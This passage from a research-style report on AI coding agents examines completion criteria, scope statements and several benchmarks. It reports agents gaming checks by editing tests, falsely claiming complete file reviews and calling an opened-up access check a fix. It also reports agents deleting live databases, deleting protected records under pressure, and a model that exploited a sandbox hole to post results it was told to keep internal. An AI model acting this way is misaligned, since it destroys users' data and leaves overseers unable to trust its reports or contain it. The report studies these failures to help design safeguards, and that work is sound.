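| How the agent received the requirements | Tasks completed | Average tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| All at the start | 40.3% | 6.9 million |
| In stages | 51.6% | 12.1 million |
| In stages, with reports of failures | 64.1% | 17.8 million |

The agent with the full requirements had only one session, while the others could work again at each stage and used far more tokens. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of receiving requirements gradually from the effect of working longer, so it doesn't show that agreeing on everything first is worse. It suggests that a complete specification isn't enough if the agent tries to satisfy it all in a single session.

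SWE-Clar and FeatureLoop also varied different things. In SWE-Clar, the agent with more complete requirements knew more about what to build. In FeatureLoop, every agent could eventually learn all the requirements, and the simulated user supplied the missing ones without being asked. The results are compatible with settling the criteria early and then having the agent work through them in small groups, with tests after each group. Neither study tested that combination directly.

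Later work sometimes broke requirements that had already been met. In 642 cases, Feng and colleagues could recheck a requirement at a later stage after it had passed its tests, and it failed in 73 of them (11.4%). All 57 of GPT-6 Astra's requirements still worked, while 13 of the 46 from xAI's Grok 4.6 failed. In one task on NextChat, a chat application, Grok repaired the first stage after a failure report, then introduced an error while working on the second. It kept adding features for the remaining four stages without fixing the error, and only one of the six requirements worked at the end.

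A user who tested only the newest feature at each stage could easily miss this. Running all the agreed tests after every change is safer. In the CSV example, if the manager later asks for a date column, the agent should test customer names with commas again.

Reporting failures to the agent didn't reliably get them fixed either. When a stage failed and the user reported up to two problems at a time, the agent got everything requested so far working within two attempts in only 15.4% of cases. In 75.3% of the runs that never recovered, the agent had skipped a relevant check of what the user would do or had checked something else instead. One agent successfully tested an internal function while the live service still used the old code. A completion criterion should therefore describe something a user can observe, such as the exported file opening in a spreadsheet program.

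In the benchmark, new requirements add to earlier ones and never replace them, so it doesn't show what agents do when a user changes their mind. Suppose the manager first asks for the rows on screen and later wants every row in the database. The old test for check 1 would reject the correct file, and an agent that tried to keep every test passing would face the sort of contradiction that ImpossibleBench creates deliberately. The user and the agent need to revise the test along with the requirement, and the user should approve the revision, since an agent that can change tests on its own can also cheat by changing them.

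### Correctness and scope

Better criteria improved correctness in these studies. SWE-Clar provides the strongest evidence because it compares the same models on the same projects with different information. TiCoder also found an improvement, but on much smaller tasks. Both results are consistent with the earlier experiments in which human developers understood requirements better when they had example tests.

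There is no comparable evidence that better criteria limited scope. Li and colleagues told their agents not to add speculative work after finishing, but they scored only whether the software met its requirements, so an agent that built extra features could still get full marks. FeatureLoop's tests of existing features would catch some damage outside the request, but not an unwanted addition that broke nothing.

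ImpossibleBench comes closest to measuring a scope boundary, because its instructions prohibited changes to the tests. The Claude models often changed the tests anyway when they couldn't pass otherwise. Making the tests read-only prevented this violation, and a deny rule could similarly protect the query files in the CSV example.

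## Feature lists and contracts in Anthropic's long coding runs

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, published in November 2025, describes a harness that sets the completion criteria before any coding and then has an agent build and test one feature at a time. A second harness followed in 2026. Both are meant to keep agents from declaring the work finished too early, and agents write most of the criteria in both.

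### A list of failing features

Anthropic built the first harness to address two failures it saw when it asked its model Opus 4.5 for a large web app, such as a clone of the chat site claude.ai. The agent tended to attempt the whole app at once and run out of context in the middle of a feature, so the agent in the next session had to guess what had happened. Later in a project, an agent starting a new session would see that much of the app existed and declare the job done.

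The first session therefore builds no features. An "initializer" agent expands the request into a list of requirements, more than 200 for the claude.ai clone, and marks every one as failing. It also writes a script that starts the app, a progress log, and a first commit (a saved version of the code). One entry in the list covers the button for starting a new chat:

- Category: functional
- Description: the button opens a fresh conversation
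- Steps: go to the main page, click the button, then check that a conversation has started, that the chat area shows its welcome state, and that the sidebar lists the conversation
- Passes: false

This is an acceptance test in ordinary language, much like check 2 in the CSV agreement.

Prabaker and Wilson (2026), in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, a talk by two Anthropic employees, describe what each later session does:

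1. Read the progress log.
2. Start the app and check that it still works.
3. Choose exactly one feature that still fails.
4. Build the feature and try it out in a browser.
5. If it works, commit the code and mark the feature as passing.
6. If other features still fail, hand over to a new session.

Seven Mental, a site with notes on the November post, adds that the agent may change only the "passes" field and may not delete or edit the test descriptions. Each rule guards against a particular failure:

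| Rule | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| The list comes first, with every entry failing | A later session sees a half-built app and declares it finished |
| One feature per session | The agent attempts everything and stops halfway |
| A progress log and regular commits | The next session has to guess what the last one did |
| A check at the start of each session | The agent adds features to an app that is already broken |
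| An end-to-end check before an entry passes | The agent marks a feature as complete after inadequate testing |
| Only the "passes" field may change | The agent removes or weakens a criterion |

The last rule is only an instruction. The team stored the list as JSON, a structured data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite JSON than ordinary formatted text, but Prabaker and Wilson note that the format doesn't prevent destructive edits. A harness could enforce the rule by comparing the list before and after each session and rejecting any change the rule forbids. This check wouldn't stop an agent from changing "false" to "true" without running the steps.

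The list also includes little about what must stay unchanged. This matters more when changing existing software, such as the manager's reporting tool, than when building an app from scratch.

### A separate agent to judge the work

In the first harness, the agent that builds a feature also decides whether it passes. Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development*, which InfoQ (2026) covered in April, describes a second design that separates these roles. The engineer who built it had found that agents confidently praised their own work even when a person could see it was mediocre. This bias was strongest in visual design, where no test gives a yes-or-no answer, but agents also showed poor judgment on tasks with verifiable results.

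The second harness has three agents. The planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a product specification. The generator builds the app in blocks of work called sprints, one feature at a time. The evaluator then clicks through the running app, tests its interface, server and database, and grades the sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade falls below a fixed threshold, the sprint fails and the generator receives a description of the problems.

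A separate evaluator is also a language model and tends to grade model-written work generously. In early runs it found real faults, judged them not serious, and approved the work anyway. It also tested superficially. Over several rounds, the engineer checked its logs for judgments that differed from their own and revised its instructions. Anthropic found it much easier to make a separate evaluator skeptical than to make a generator critical of its own work. After tuning, the evaluator still missed small layout problems and bugs in deeply nested features.

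### Agreeing on "done" before each sprint

Before each sprint, the generator and evaluator negotiate a contract. The generator proposes what it will build and how to verify it. The evaluator objects to excessive scope, weak tests or missing edge cases, and the two exchange files until they agree. The generator writes code only after that. For one app, the contract for the third sprint had 27 criteria, all for a level editor.

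The contract is necessary because the planner's specification is deliberately general. The engineer worried that a technical mistake in a detailed early specification would spread through everything built on it. Wilson reported a similar problem with the first harness, where later sessions had to implement mistaken design decisions from the original feature list. For much the same reason, agile teams settle the details of a requirement shortly before they build it.

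Detailed criteria also made the evaluator's complaints more useful. According to Prabaker and Wilson, the generator could use a precise failed check to identify what to repair, whereas broad criteria tended to produce broad complaints. The evaluator's findings included a logic error that affected the delete key and a mistake, missed by the unit tests, in how the server matched web addresses.

But the contract is an agreement between two copies of a model, and the user takes no part in the negotiation after supplying the opening request. The evaluator can flag a weak test, but it has no more information than the generator about what the user meant. A misunderstanding in the planner's specification can therefore carry over into the contract and its tests, as it can with Kiro.

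### One game maker, built twice

Anthropic compared the harness with a single agent by giving both the same request for a 2D retro game maker with a level editor, a sprite editor (sprites are the game's small images), character behaviors and a playable test mode. Both used Opus 4.5. Prabaker and Wilson report that the harness run took about six hours and cost about $200. Anthropic says the harness cost more than 20 times as much as the single agent, so the single agent cost less than about $10.

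The single agent's app looked plausible, but the games didn't work. Characters appeared on screen but didn't respond to the keyboard, because the code that defined them was not properly connected to the code that ran the game. In the harness's version, the engineer could move a character and play, although the character overlapped with a platform after jumping, and an impassable wall blocked the level. The interface was also more polished, but it still didn't make clear that users had to create sprites before filling a level.

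This is the developer's own demonstration, with one run of each kind, and the engineer who built the harness judged the results. It can't show how much the contract contributed, because the harness also had a planner, an evaluator and a far larger budget. A fairer comparison would also give the single agent $200, perhaps with an instruction to play the game and fix whatever failed. The single agent's failure was basic enough that one criterion, such as "pressing an arrow key moves the character", might have caught it.

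### Whether the planner enlarges the request

The request listed four features, and the planner expanded it into a specification of 16 features in ten sprints. The additions included sound and music, an animation system, shareable links to finished games, and AI tools for drawing sprites and designing levels. The planner was following the engineer's instructions to be ambitious about scope and look for places to add AI features. The request's wording, "features including", also left room for more. But most of the specification would be scope creep for a user who wanted only the four.

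Anthropic reports that removing the planner caused the opposite problem. The generator "under-scoped", which means it started building without a specification and produced an app with fewer features. This is a drawback in a demonstration meant to produce an impressive app, but an employee who asked for an export button might prefer the smaller result.

The evaluator can reject work that goes beyond the planner's specification, but it has no basis for rejecting something the planner added, because the harness regularly gives it and the generator that specification as a reference. Böckeler's trial of Kiro had the same weakness, though Kiro did give her the document to approve. The simplest remedy would be to pause after the planner finishes and let the user delete features, which would take a few minutes for a list of 16. A list of 200 is harder to review, though an agent cloning an existing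 site has less to invent because it can copy most of the features.

Repeated evaluation can also enlarge the work. In a related experiment on web page design, the generator revised each page over five to 15 rounds, and its code tended to become more complex as it tried more ambitious solutions. Later versions were generally better, but the engineer regularly preferred a version from a middle round. The criteria also influenced the designs before any feedback. For instance, a phrase about "museum quality" made the pages look more alike.

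### What newer models made unnecessary

Some parts of the harness compensated for weaknesses that later models didn't have. Sonnet 4.5 would wrap up its work too soon as it approached its perceived context limit, a habit Anthropic calls "context anxiety". To prevent this, the harness cleared the context and started a new session from written notes. Opus 4.5 didn't have this habit, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* calls the resets "dead weight".

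The engineer tried to simplify the harness further by cutting it back drastically, but couldn't reproduce the earlier results and switched to removing one part at a time. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 during this work, and the engineer expected it to need less support. The engineer first removed the sprints, along with the step of agreeing on a contract before each one. The generator now built the whole app in one stretch, and the evaluator checked it only at the end. The engineer kept the planner to prevent under-scoping. The evaluator was still worth using for work at the edge of the model's abilities, but was "unnecessary overhead" for tasks the model already did reliably.

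Anthropic used the simplified harness to build a music production program. The run took about four hours and cost $124. The generator worked coherently for more than two hours but still handed over unfinished work. The evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, although the specification had explicitly called for this. In the second round, it found that the record button changed its appearance without recording anything. The finished program could produce a short song, but the evaluator was little help with the quality of the music because Claude can't hear.

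The need for small blocks of work therefore seems to have shrunk faster than the need for someone to check the result. Agents can do some of that checking themselves if it doesn't depend on their opinion. In Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop*, a course for engineers, the agent runs the tests and the build, takes a screenshot, and repeats its work until the check passes, before a person sees any of it. An agent may still exploit a flawed test, as ImpossibleBench showed.

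### Agents that claim a complete review

Independent research supports the decision not to rely on an agent's own report. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested 12 models on five file-review tasks. Two involved documents, such as a collection of mathematical proofs, and three involved code, such as a billing service that needed a security audit. The tasks were feasible, and the files fit in every model's context. The user also asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review, so an agent that skipped files had an obvious place to say so.

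The researchers measured coverage from the record of tool calls. They counted a file as read if at least one line unique to it appeared in the agent's context. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared this record with the final report. It classified incomplete reviews by whether the agent admitted the gap, didn't mention it, or falsely claimed to have read everything. The table shows five of the models and the total for all 12.

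| Model | Runs that read every file | Incomplete runs with a false claim of full coverage | Incomplete runs that left out the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 73.6% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 57.6% | 37.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 51.7% | 13.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59.0% | 0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 9.8% | 65.9% |
| All 12 models (1,140 runs) | 32.1% | 52.8% | 27.5% |

When a review was incomplete, agents said so only 19.6% of the time. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. In another experiment with six models, requiring the agent to divide the work among subagents increased coverage, but when reviews were still incomplete, agents failed to disclose this between 83% and 100% of the time.

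The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Some of this difference may come from the tasks, because the figures combine several scenarios and the defects were harder to find in some than in others.

Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward agents for appearing to finish, but they didn't test this. They also warn against applying their rates to all agent work, because they developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, and simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behavior. Their measurement is still useful for completion criteria, because a harness can check from the tool calls whether an agent has read every file. It could then send the agent back to the unopened files without asking it whether the review was complete.

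Many criteria are harder to check this way, because agents can do real work and still miss what the user needed. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), 69.3% of the unfaithful claims overstated the success of the task. One agent passed 225 tests, pushed its changes to an online repository and reported "Done", but the changes went to the wrong place, so the pull request the user wanted updated was unchanged. An end-to-end check would have had to include the pull request itself.

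### Criteria written before the game exists

*3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on longer builds, using a benchmark of 108 browser games, each with a specification of 2,500 to 5,100 words. A separate agent reads the finished description of a game and writes the acceptance criteria before any code exists. Each criterion must cover a single objective, take its expected values from the description, and avoid vague words such as "sufficient". In one game, for example, attacking the enemy base must do no damage while its defensive turret still stands.

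The building agent started from an empty folder, wrote a plan, and was instructed to keep building and playtesting until the game met every criterion. The median build took between 2.6 and 7.9 hours, depending on the model. The researchers then broke each criterion into smaller requirements and had other agents write tests for them. These tests checked the game's rules but not its appearance. Human players also compared pairs of games without knowing which model had built each one.

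| Model | Score on the criteria (of 100) | Expected win rate with players | Debugging by type checks and unit tests | Debugging by full builds and project tests | Debugging by live browser checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 64.7 | 69.1% | 8.4% | 83.3% | 8.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 59.8 | 25.9% | 63.5% | 17.7% | 16.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.4 | 69.2% | 11.2% | 76.8% | 11.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2 | 35.8% | 63.4% | 15.2% | 21.1% |

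Even the best model missed more than a third of the available points, so clear criteria and an instruction to meet them all did not ensure that agents met them. Some points were lost because builds stalled before producing a playable game, rather than because an agent declared the work finished too early. Every agent received criteria, so the benchmark doesn't measure how much the criteria improved the games.

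Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra scored almost the same on the criteria, but players strongly preferred Astra's games. Bai and colleagues attribute this to the preferred agents checking the running game while the others relied on isolated tests. Their figures only partly support this explanation. The preferred models spent a far larger share of their debugging on full builds and project tests, but Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 spent a larger share on live browser checks. Each model also ran in only one harness, so the effect of testing habits is hard to separate from the effects of other differences.

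The agents missed points for reasons other than forgetting the task. An AI reviewer sampled actions from the logs of three of the models and judged that 96% to 100% still served the game the user had asked for. On the largest tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol followed its original plan less closely near the end, but nearly all of the off-plan work still served the goal, and much of it had been approved after the agent wrote the plan. For builds like these, a harness that tests each criterion itself before letting the agent finish would probably help more than a reminder of the goal.

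## What a written scope statement changes

The exclusion in the CSV agreement is meant to protect the query code, but writing a limit down may not change what an agent does. In May 2026, Qu and colleagues tested whether it does by giving agents the same tasks with and without a statement of what they were authorized to do.

### What counts as overeager

The researchers define an overeager action as follows:

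> Overeager(op) ≡ op ∉ A ∧ (ΔΣ_write(op) ≠ ∅ ∨ ΔΣ_read(op) ∩ R ≠ ∅)

Here, op is a single action, such as deleting a file, and A is the set of actions that the user's prompt authorizes, explicitly or implicitly. Σ is the state of the agent's environment, including its files, running programs and network connections. ΔΣ_write(op) is what the action changes in that state, and ΔΣ_read(op) is what it reads. R is a predefined list of places that hold sensitive information, such as the file where a terminal records past commands. In words, an action is overeager if the prompt doesn't authorize it and it either changes something or reads something sensitive.

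In the cleanup example from the opening section, the user's casual request authorizes the agent to delete the two junk files, "scratch.tmp" and ".DS_Store". Deleting ".env.old", the backup of the credentials, is overeager because the request doesn't authorize it and it changes the file system. Reading the project's README file unnecessarily would not be overeager, and neither would planning to delete the backup but then leaving it alone, because neither changes the file system. When the researchers gave this task to four agents, each left a different set of files in place, and three deleted the backup.

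A is the hard part of the definition because it includes actions that the prompt only implies. The researchers settle this in advance by writing "traps", automatic checks that fire if, for instance, the backup is missing at the end. A run counts as overeager if at least one trap fires. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) instead uses a language model to judge whether the agent exceeded the user's "effective mandate", meaning what a reasonable user would think they had authorized. The model scores how far the agent went beyond the mandate and, separately, how serious the consequences were. This suits ordinary requests better, since nobody has to predict every mistake, but the result depends on the model's judgment.

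The traps can produce false positives. Two people re-examined 50 runs and cleared six that the automatic checks had flagged. All six involved one type of scenario, about unsafe handling of temporary files, where a check could fire for no good reason. These scenarios make up only 3% of the benchmark, but in one repetition they contributed about 2 percentage points of Claude Code's 12.4% violation rate.

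### The same requests with and without a consent block

The researchers began with a pilot of 76 scenarios, each written with and without a block headed "Scope of consent". Claude Code attempted both versions using three different models, with command approval prompts turned off. The table shows how often it took at least one overeager action.

| Model in Claude Code | With the block | Without the block |
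|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

Without the block, the number of scenarios in which GLM-4.6 committed a violation rose from 0 to 13 of the 76. The differences were statistically significant for all three models. Most runs stayed within scope even without the block, and two of the models still crossed a boundary in three scenarios each when they had it.

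Some violations look like success at first. In one scenario, a user asked Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, to fix a failing test for an administrator page, which gave the error "unauthorized". The agent rewrote the access check to let everyone through. The test passed, and the agent reported the change as a fix.

Each pair of prompts differed only in the block, so the pilot is good evidence that the block caused the difference in these scenarios. But the researchers selected the scenarios by hand to cover different types of violation, and they describe the result as an upper limit for tasks that are especially sensitive to wording. The rates were also unstable. Without the block, MiniMax-M2.7's rate was 21.1% with one random seed and 6.6% with another, and the lower figure is not far above its rate with the block.

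### A much smaller effect in the full benchmark

The full benchmark has 500 scenarios that differ in prompt style, file complexity, the number of distracting files, the choice of traps, and how clearly the user's limits are stated. About a third of the scenarios state no limits, a third only hint at them in the README file, and a third explicitly list what is out of scope.

| Statement of limits | GLM-4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 |
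|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 13.2% |
| Hint in the README file | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Explicit | 11.8% | 10.1% |

The effect for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 points in the pilot to 2.6 in the full benchmark. Both models had fewer violations when the limits were clearer, but neither trend was statistically significant. A standard calculation from the GLM-4.6 figures gives a 95% range for the effect of an explicit statement, from about 10 fewer violations per 100 runs to about 5 more. The full benchmark therefore can't establish that the statement helped, but it does make an average effect as large as the pilot's very unlikely. The paper's abstract reports only the 17.1-point effect.

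Several things could explain the difference. The full benchmark includes many tasks in which the agent wouldn't have overstepped anyway. With GLM-4.6, nine of the 24 types of violation didn't occur in any of three repetitions, and a scope statement can't reduce a rate of zero. The comparison is also noisier because it uses different scenarios, whereas the pilot compared two versions of the same one. The other features may also matter more than the statement, or change how much it helps.

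This suggests that a scope statement helps users most when the request could easily lead the agent to do too much, as "tidy up this folder" could. It probably adds little to a request to correct one spelling mistake. The manager's request for CSV export seems closer to the folder example, because the simplest way to build the export involves code that other people depend on.

### Different harnesses, conflicting results

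The choice of harness made a larger difference than the scope statement. On the full benchmark, Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but in only 1.1% in OpenHands, an open-source harness. Across the three models tested in every harness, OpenHands also completed more tasks (74.8%, compared with 69.9% for Claude Code), so its lower rate of overstepping wasn't merely the result of doing less. The OpenHands figures leave out runs that timed out, however.

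Qu and colleagues attribute this to OpenHands asking the user before it continues. That explanation is doubtful, because their appendix lists a setting that turned off OpenHands' confirmation prompts. The 27.7% figure is also uncertain, because the paper's results imply that 44 of the 500 runs behind it had a violation of the most serious kind, yet the paper reports only 14 such violations in total.

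A follow-up experiment in *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reversed the ranking. It tested four harnesses with five models each, with 10,000 runs in total. The table compares the two experiments for Sonnet 4.6.

| Harness | Overeager runs, first benchmark | Overeager runs, SNARE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 19.6% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 11.0% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 11.2% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 42.8% |

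The main reason is probably a broader definition of a violation. SNARE also flags a run if the agent leaves behind or removes a file without being asked to, even if no trap fires. The average rate for the traps alone stayed below 7%, so most of the flagged runs must come from this new rule. SNARE acknowledges that the rule counts changes a user would have accepted, such as a harmless scratch file left in the project. This may explain part of OpenHands' score.

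SNARE's overall figure, 19.51% of runs, does not estimate how often agents overstep in ordinary use either. SNARE used part of each harness's runs for the kinds of scenario that had already produced violations, and it added pressure to the prompts and files. Some prompts included a claim that a demonstration was five minutes away. Others ended with "Feel free to clean up anything else," which arguably authorizes some of the extra work.

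Both experiments found that the harness matters a great deal. In SNARE, it accounted for 56% of the explained variation between harness-model pairs, compared with 21% for the model. But their results for OpenHands differ so much that neither experiment is a good basis for choosing a harness.

### Matching the text or understanding the limit

Qu and colleagues designed the first experiment partly to argue that benchmarks whose prompts spell out the authorized scope would make agents look more careful than they are with the short, vague requests people actually write. In their view, an agent given such a prompt stops inferring the limits and matches its actions against the text.

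That concern is reasonable for someone who wants to measure an agent's judgment. A user who wants to keep the credentials can read the same pilot as practical advice. An agreement is mostly meant to replace guesses with written terms, and the backup survives whether the agent understood why it mattered or only found it on a list.

The two readings predict different results for anything the statement leaves out. If agents only match the text, an exclusion for the query code would protect that code but not, for example, the settings file that controls when the monthly email goes out. It might even make the agent treat everything unlisted as permitted. If the statement makes agents more careful in general, it would protect the settings file too. The experiment can't distinguish between the two readings because it recorded only whether a violation occurred, not how the agent decided. It also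 had no version with an equally long block of unrelated text in place of the statement, which would have shown whether the statement's content mattered.

A better test would put three sensitive files in the folder, name two of them in the statement, and count how often agents damage the third. Until someone runs that test, users would be sensible to add a general rule to the specific exclusions, such as requiring the agent to ask before changing any file the export doesn't need.

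### Which missing details matter most

A request can also leave unclear what the agent should change. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* using UnderSpecBench, a benchmark of 69 kinds of task from the day-to-day running of software, such as deleting old branches, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. They based each task on a documented incident, a known vulnerability or the behavior of a real tool.

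For every task, they wrote one fully explicit instruction and derived 31 others from it by varying three things:

- how clearly the user states the intended action (four levels)
- how precisely the user identifies the object to act on (four levels)
- whether the action affects a contained system or a shared, live one (two levels)

This gives 32 instructions per task and 2,208 in total. The files, tools and correct action stayed the same, so differences in the results should come from the wording. Automatic checks compared the system before and after each run to determine whether the agent performed the intended action, changed the wrong object, or did something broader or more destructive than necessary. The agents worked without approval prompts.

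Across five combinations of harness and model, between 55.8% and 67.8% of the runs in which the agent acted crossed at least one boundary. The paper's abstract presents this as a share of all runs, but agents often asked a question or stopped instead of acting. Across all runs, the violation rate was between 27.0% and 46.3%. In the table behind these figures, safe successes, violations and runs that achieved nothing should add up to 100%, but they add up to between 115% and 121%. The error is most likely in the column for runs that achieved nothing, since the other two columns fit the reported rates of action.

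Leaving the target unclear did by far the most damage. The table covers only runs where the agent acted, and shows how often it did the right thing and nothing more.

| Detail | Clearest wording or contained system | Vaguest wording or live system |
|---|---|---|
| Object to act on | 67.9% | 8.6% |
| Intended action | 50.9% | 29.4% |
| Reach of the action | 42.4% | 43.0% |

When an instruction identified an object only by a phrase like "the old one", agents usually picked a plausible candidate from the files around them, and they changed a wrong object in 75.1% of the runs in which they acted. They could often work out a vaguely worded action if the object was unique. They acted about as often, and about as well, whether or not a mistake would affect a live system.

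Agents also asked more questions as the target became less clear, presumably because they could see the candidates and ask which one the user meant. Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code asked in 44.5% of runs, while DeepSeek-v4 in OpenCode, another open-source harness, asked in 1.7%. The harness mattered here too, as Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in OpenAI's own Codex as in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect this is because Codex gives the model an explicit tool for asking the user, but they didn't test this.

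*OverAct* (2026) found a similar pattern in how agents access information. Across seven models, agents accessed more than the request strictly required, and this happened much more often when the request was less specific. The benchmark's standard is deliberately strict, so some of the extra access may be harmless.

The models in UnderSpecBench were mostly small or inexpensive, and a stronger model may guess better. No user was there to answer questions, so a model that asked a sensible one got no credit for completing the task. The comparison is still informative because only the wording changed, and it suggests that the easiest way to improve a request is to name the exact file, branch or server. For the CSV export, the manager should identify the query files by name, since "the code behind the reports" could also describe the code that displays them.

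But naming the target is not enough. Agents went beyond the necessary scope in almost a third of the runs in which they acted on a fully identified object. The problem was worst in infrastructure and monitoring tasks, where one change can affect many live services: 77.2% of those runs did so, compared with 16.0% for build and release workflows. A person can ask for a change to one service's alert and get a changed rule for every service, unless a written exclusion or someone checking the change prevents it.

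### How often agents keep to stated limits

A scope statement protects the user's work only to the extent that the agent follows it. *ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) measured this by adding 2,836 constraints to 358 real programming tasks, about eight per task. The categories of constraint came from what developers had asked of coding agents in practice. A typical instruction might allow changes only in one folder, require the agent to reproduce the bug before fixing it, and ask for a list of the commands it ran.

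Checks of the code and the agent's recorded actions determined whether the agent had met each constraint. Simple rules checked things like which files had changed, and a language model judged the rest. On a sample of 480 checks, the model agreed with the majority of five engineers 89.4% of the time.

Claude Opus 4.8 in Cline, a coding harness, did best of 19 combinations of model and harness. It met 70.1% of the individual constraints but met every constraint in only 19.0% of tasks. The other 18 combinations met every constraint in 1.0% to 12.3% of tasks. Constraints didn't noticeably prevent agents from finishing. Opus 4.8 completed 43.6% of tasks with them and 45.3% without, and across the 14 combinations in the main comparison, completion averaged 0.7 points higher with constraints. Opus 4.8 therefore produced working code but broke at least one constraint in at least 24.6% of tasks.

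The 19.0% sounds worse than it is, because a single missing item in the agent's final report counts as much as a change to a forbidden file. Some instructions also contained two conflicting constraints and told the agent which to put first. An agent that correctly gave up the less important one still failed the test of full compliance. Five engineers judged 94% of a sample of constraints feasible. If the remaining 6% were spread evenly, about four in ten tasks would have at least one constraint that the agent couldn't meet without failing the task.

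Arithmetic also explains much of the gap. An agent that meets each of eight constraints 70% of the time would meet all eight in only about 6% of tasks if its failures were independent. With three constraints, the figure would be 34%. The actual figure was 19.0%, so the failures evidently clustered, but the calculation still favors a short agreement. A user who adds five preferences about code style to one vital exclusion makes the agent much less likely to follow the whole list. The benchmark didn't compare shorter and longer lists for the same task, though, so it can't show whether the extra items also make the agent more likely to violate the exclusion.

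Limits on what to change were among the easier constraints to meet. In the main comparison, agents met 66.6% of them on average, compared with 50.1% of constraints on how to carry out the work and 41.0% of those on what to report. Zhu and colleagues suggest that an agent can often respect a boundary by being conservative, but has to pay attention throughout the task to follow a required order of steps. Agents still failed to meet a third of the limits on scope, even though the user had written them down. The weak result for reporting is another reason to compare the query files before and after the run instead of relying on the agent's summary.

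Where the user writes a limit may also matter. *MTAC-IFBench* (2026) tested agents over several rounds of requests and found that they kept following limits in a project's policy files, the standing instructions stored with the code, more reliably than limits in the user's messages. Agents also had more trouble with a changed limit than with a new one, perhaps because the old version was still in the conversation. If the manager later allows edits to one of the query files, correcting the written agreement would be safer than adding a remark in the chat.

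More worryingly, SNARE found 26 scenarios in which at least 80% of the harness and model pairs tested committed a violation. In seven of these, the agent was explicitly denied permission, and all 19 pairs failed one of the seven, which involved skipping an unreliable test. But in six of the 26, the agent was explicitly given permission, and all 19 pairs failed two of those as well. Many of the violations may therefore come from the strict rule about added and removed files, not from agents ignoring a denial.

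### When a limit stands in the way of finishing

In 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a software company that car-rental businesses relied on. According to Ji and colleagues, the user had meant the agent to work only on a test system, but the instruction didn't enforce that limit. A clearer scope statement might have helped.

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit, a software company, deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the system. The deletion affected 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 of companies, according to the AI Incident Database entry that Qu and colleagues cite in SNARE. The incident shows that declaring a freeze does not remove an agent's permission to write to the database, but one case can't show how often agents ignore a freeze.

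*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) collected 44 real-world examples of agents exceeding the scope of an instruction, from sources such as online forums, news reports and research papers. The collection wasn't designed to measure how common such cases are. The paper used the examples to build test scenarios, most of which involve the ordinary pressures of delegated work and no malicious user.

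One such pressure is a task that the agent can't finish within the rules. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, created three such tasks. In the first, the user told the agent to bring a store of records back under its size limit. The store was still too large after the agent had deleted everything the written procedure allowed, so it could only succeed by deleting records under a legal hold. To finish the second task, the agent had to release software without the required approval. To finish the third, it had to send a partner a customer list that a privacy policy didn't allow it to share in full. In all three, the agent could stop and report the problem instead.

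The researchers ran four models with and without added pressure to finish. The pressure was a line in the task, "don't leave it unfinished", and up to six reminders to continue if the agent tried to stop early. It doubled the share of runs that broke the rule, from 29.2% to 58.3%. The one commercial model never broke the rule without the pressure but did so in 27.1% of runs with it.

They then kept the push and added a scripted user, who spoke to the agent after each step of its plan. With the three open-weights models, which anyone can download and run, agents broke the rule in 65.3% of runs when the user expressed trust in the agent and told it to keep going. The rate was 41.7% when the user instead asked whether the agent was confident in what it had just done, and why. The question didn't hint at the rule. Having to justify an action seems to have made some agents notice the problem or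 take it seriously.

Nobody can ask such questions during an unattended run, so the researchers also tried a written substitute. They told the agent to record each decision in a scratchpad, along with the file or instruction it relied on. With no user present, this lowered violations from 51.4% to 35.4%. But one of the three models tested, gpt-oss-20b, broke the rule exactly as often as before, even though it filled in the scratchpad every time.

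The experiment shows how a request to finish can undermine a limit written elsewhere. It used only three tasks, all impossible by design, so it overstates the danger for most work. The user's instruction also gave the agent no guidance for a task it couldn't complete, which the stop rule in the CSV agreement provides. Lee and colleagues didn't test such a rule, but a similar option to stop reduced cheating in ImpossibleBench.

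Lee and colleagues compare their tasks with an incident that OpenAI described in July 2026 in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*. During an internal evaluation, OpenAI told a model to post its results only to an internal Slack channel. According to the benchmark's documentation, participants should submit results publicly on GitHub, and the model followed that instead. Its sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it, blocked access to GitHub, so the model found a vulnerability in the sandbox and submitted the results.

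The user's statement in that case was short, specific and in force, but the agent had a second document with a conflicting instruction. This could easily happen in an ordinary project. If the manager's company has a guide that requires developers to clean up any query code they come across, the agent might follow the guide and break the exclusion. Stating that the agreement takes priority over other project documents would help, although the OpenAI model's instruction already included the word "only" and that wasn't enough.

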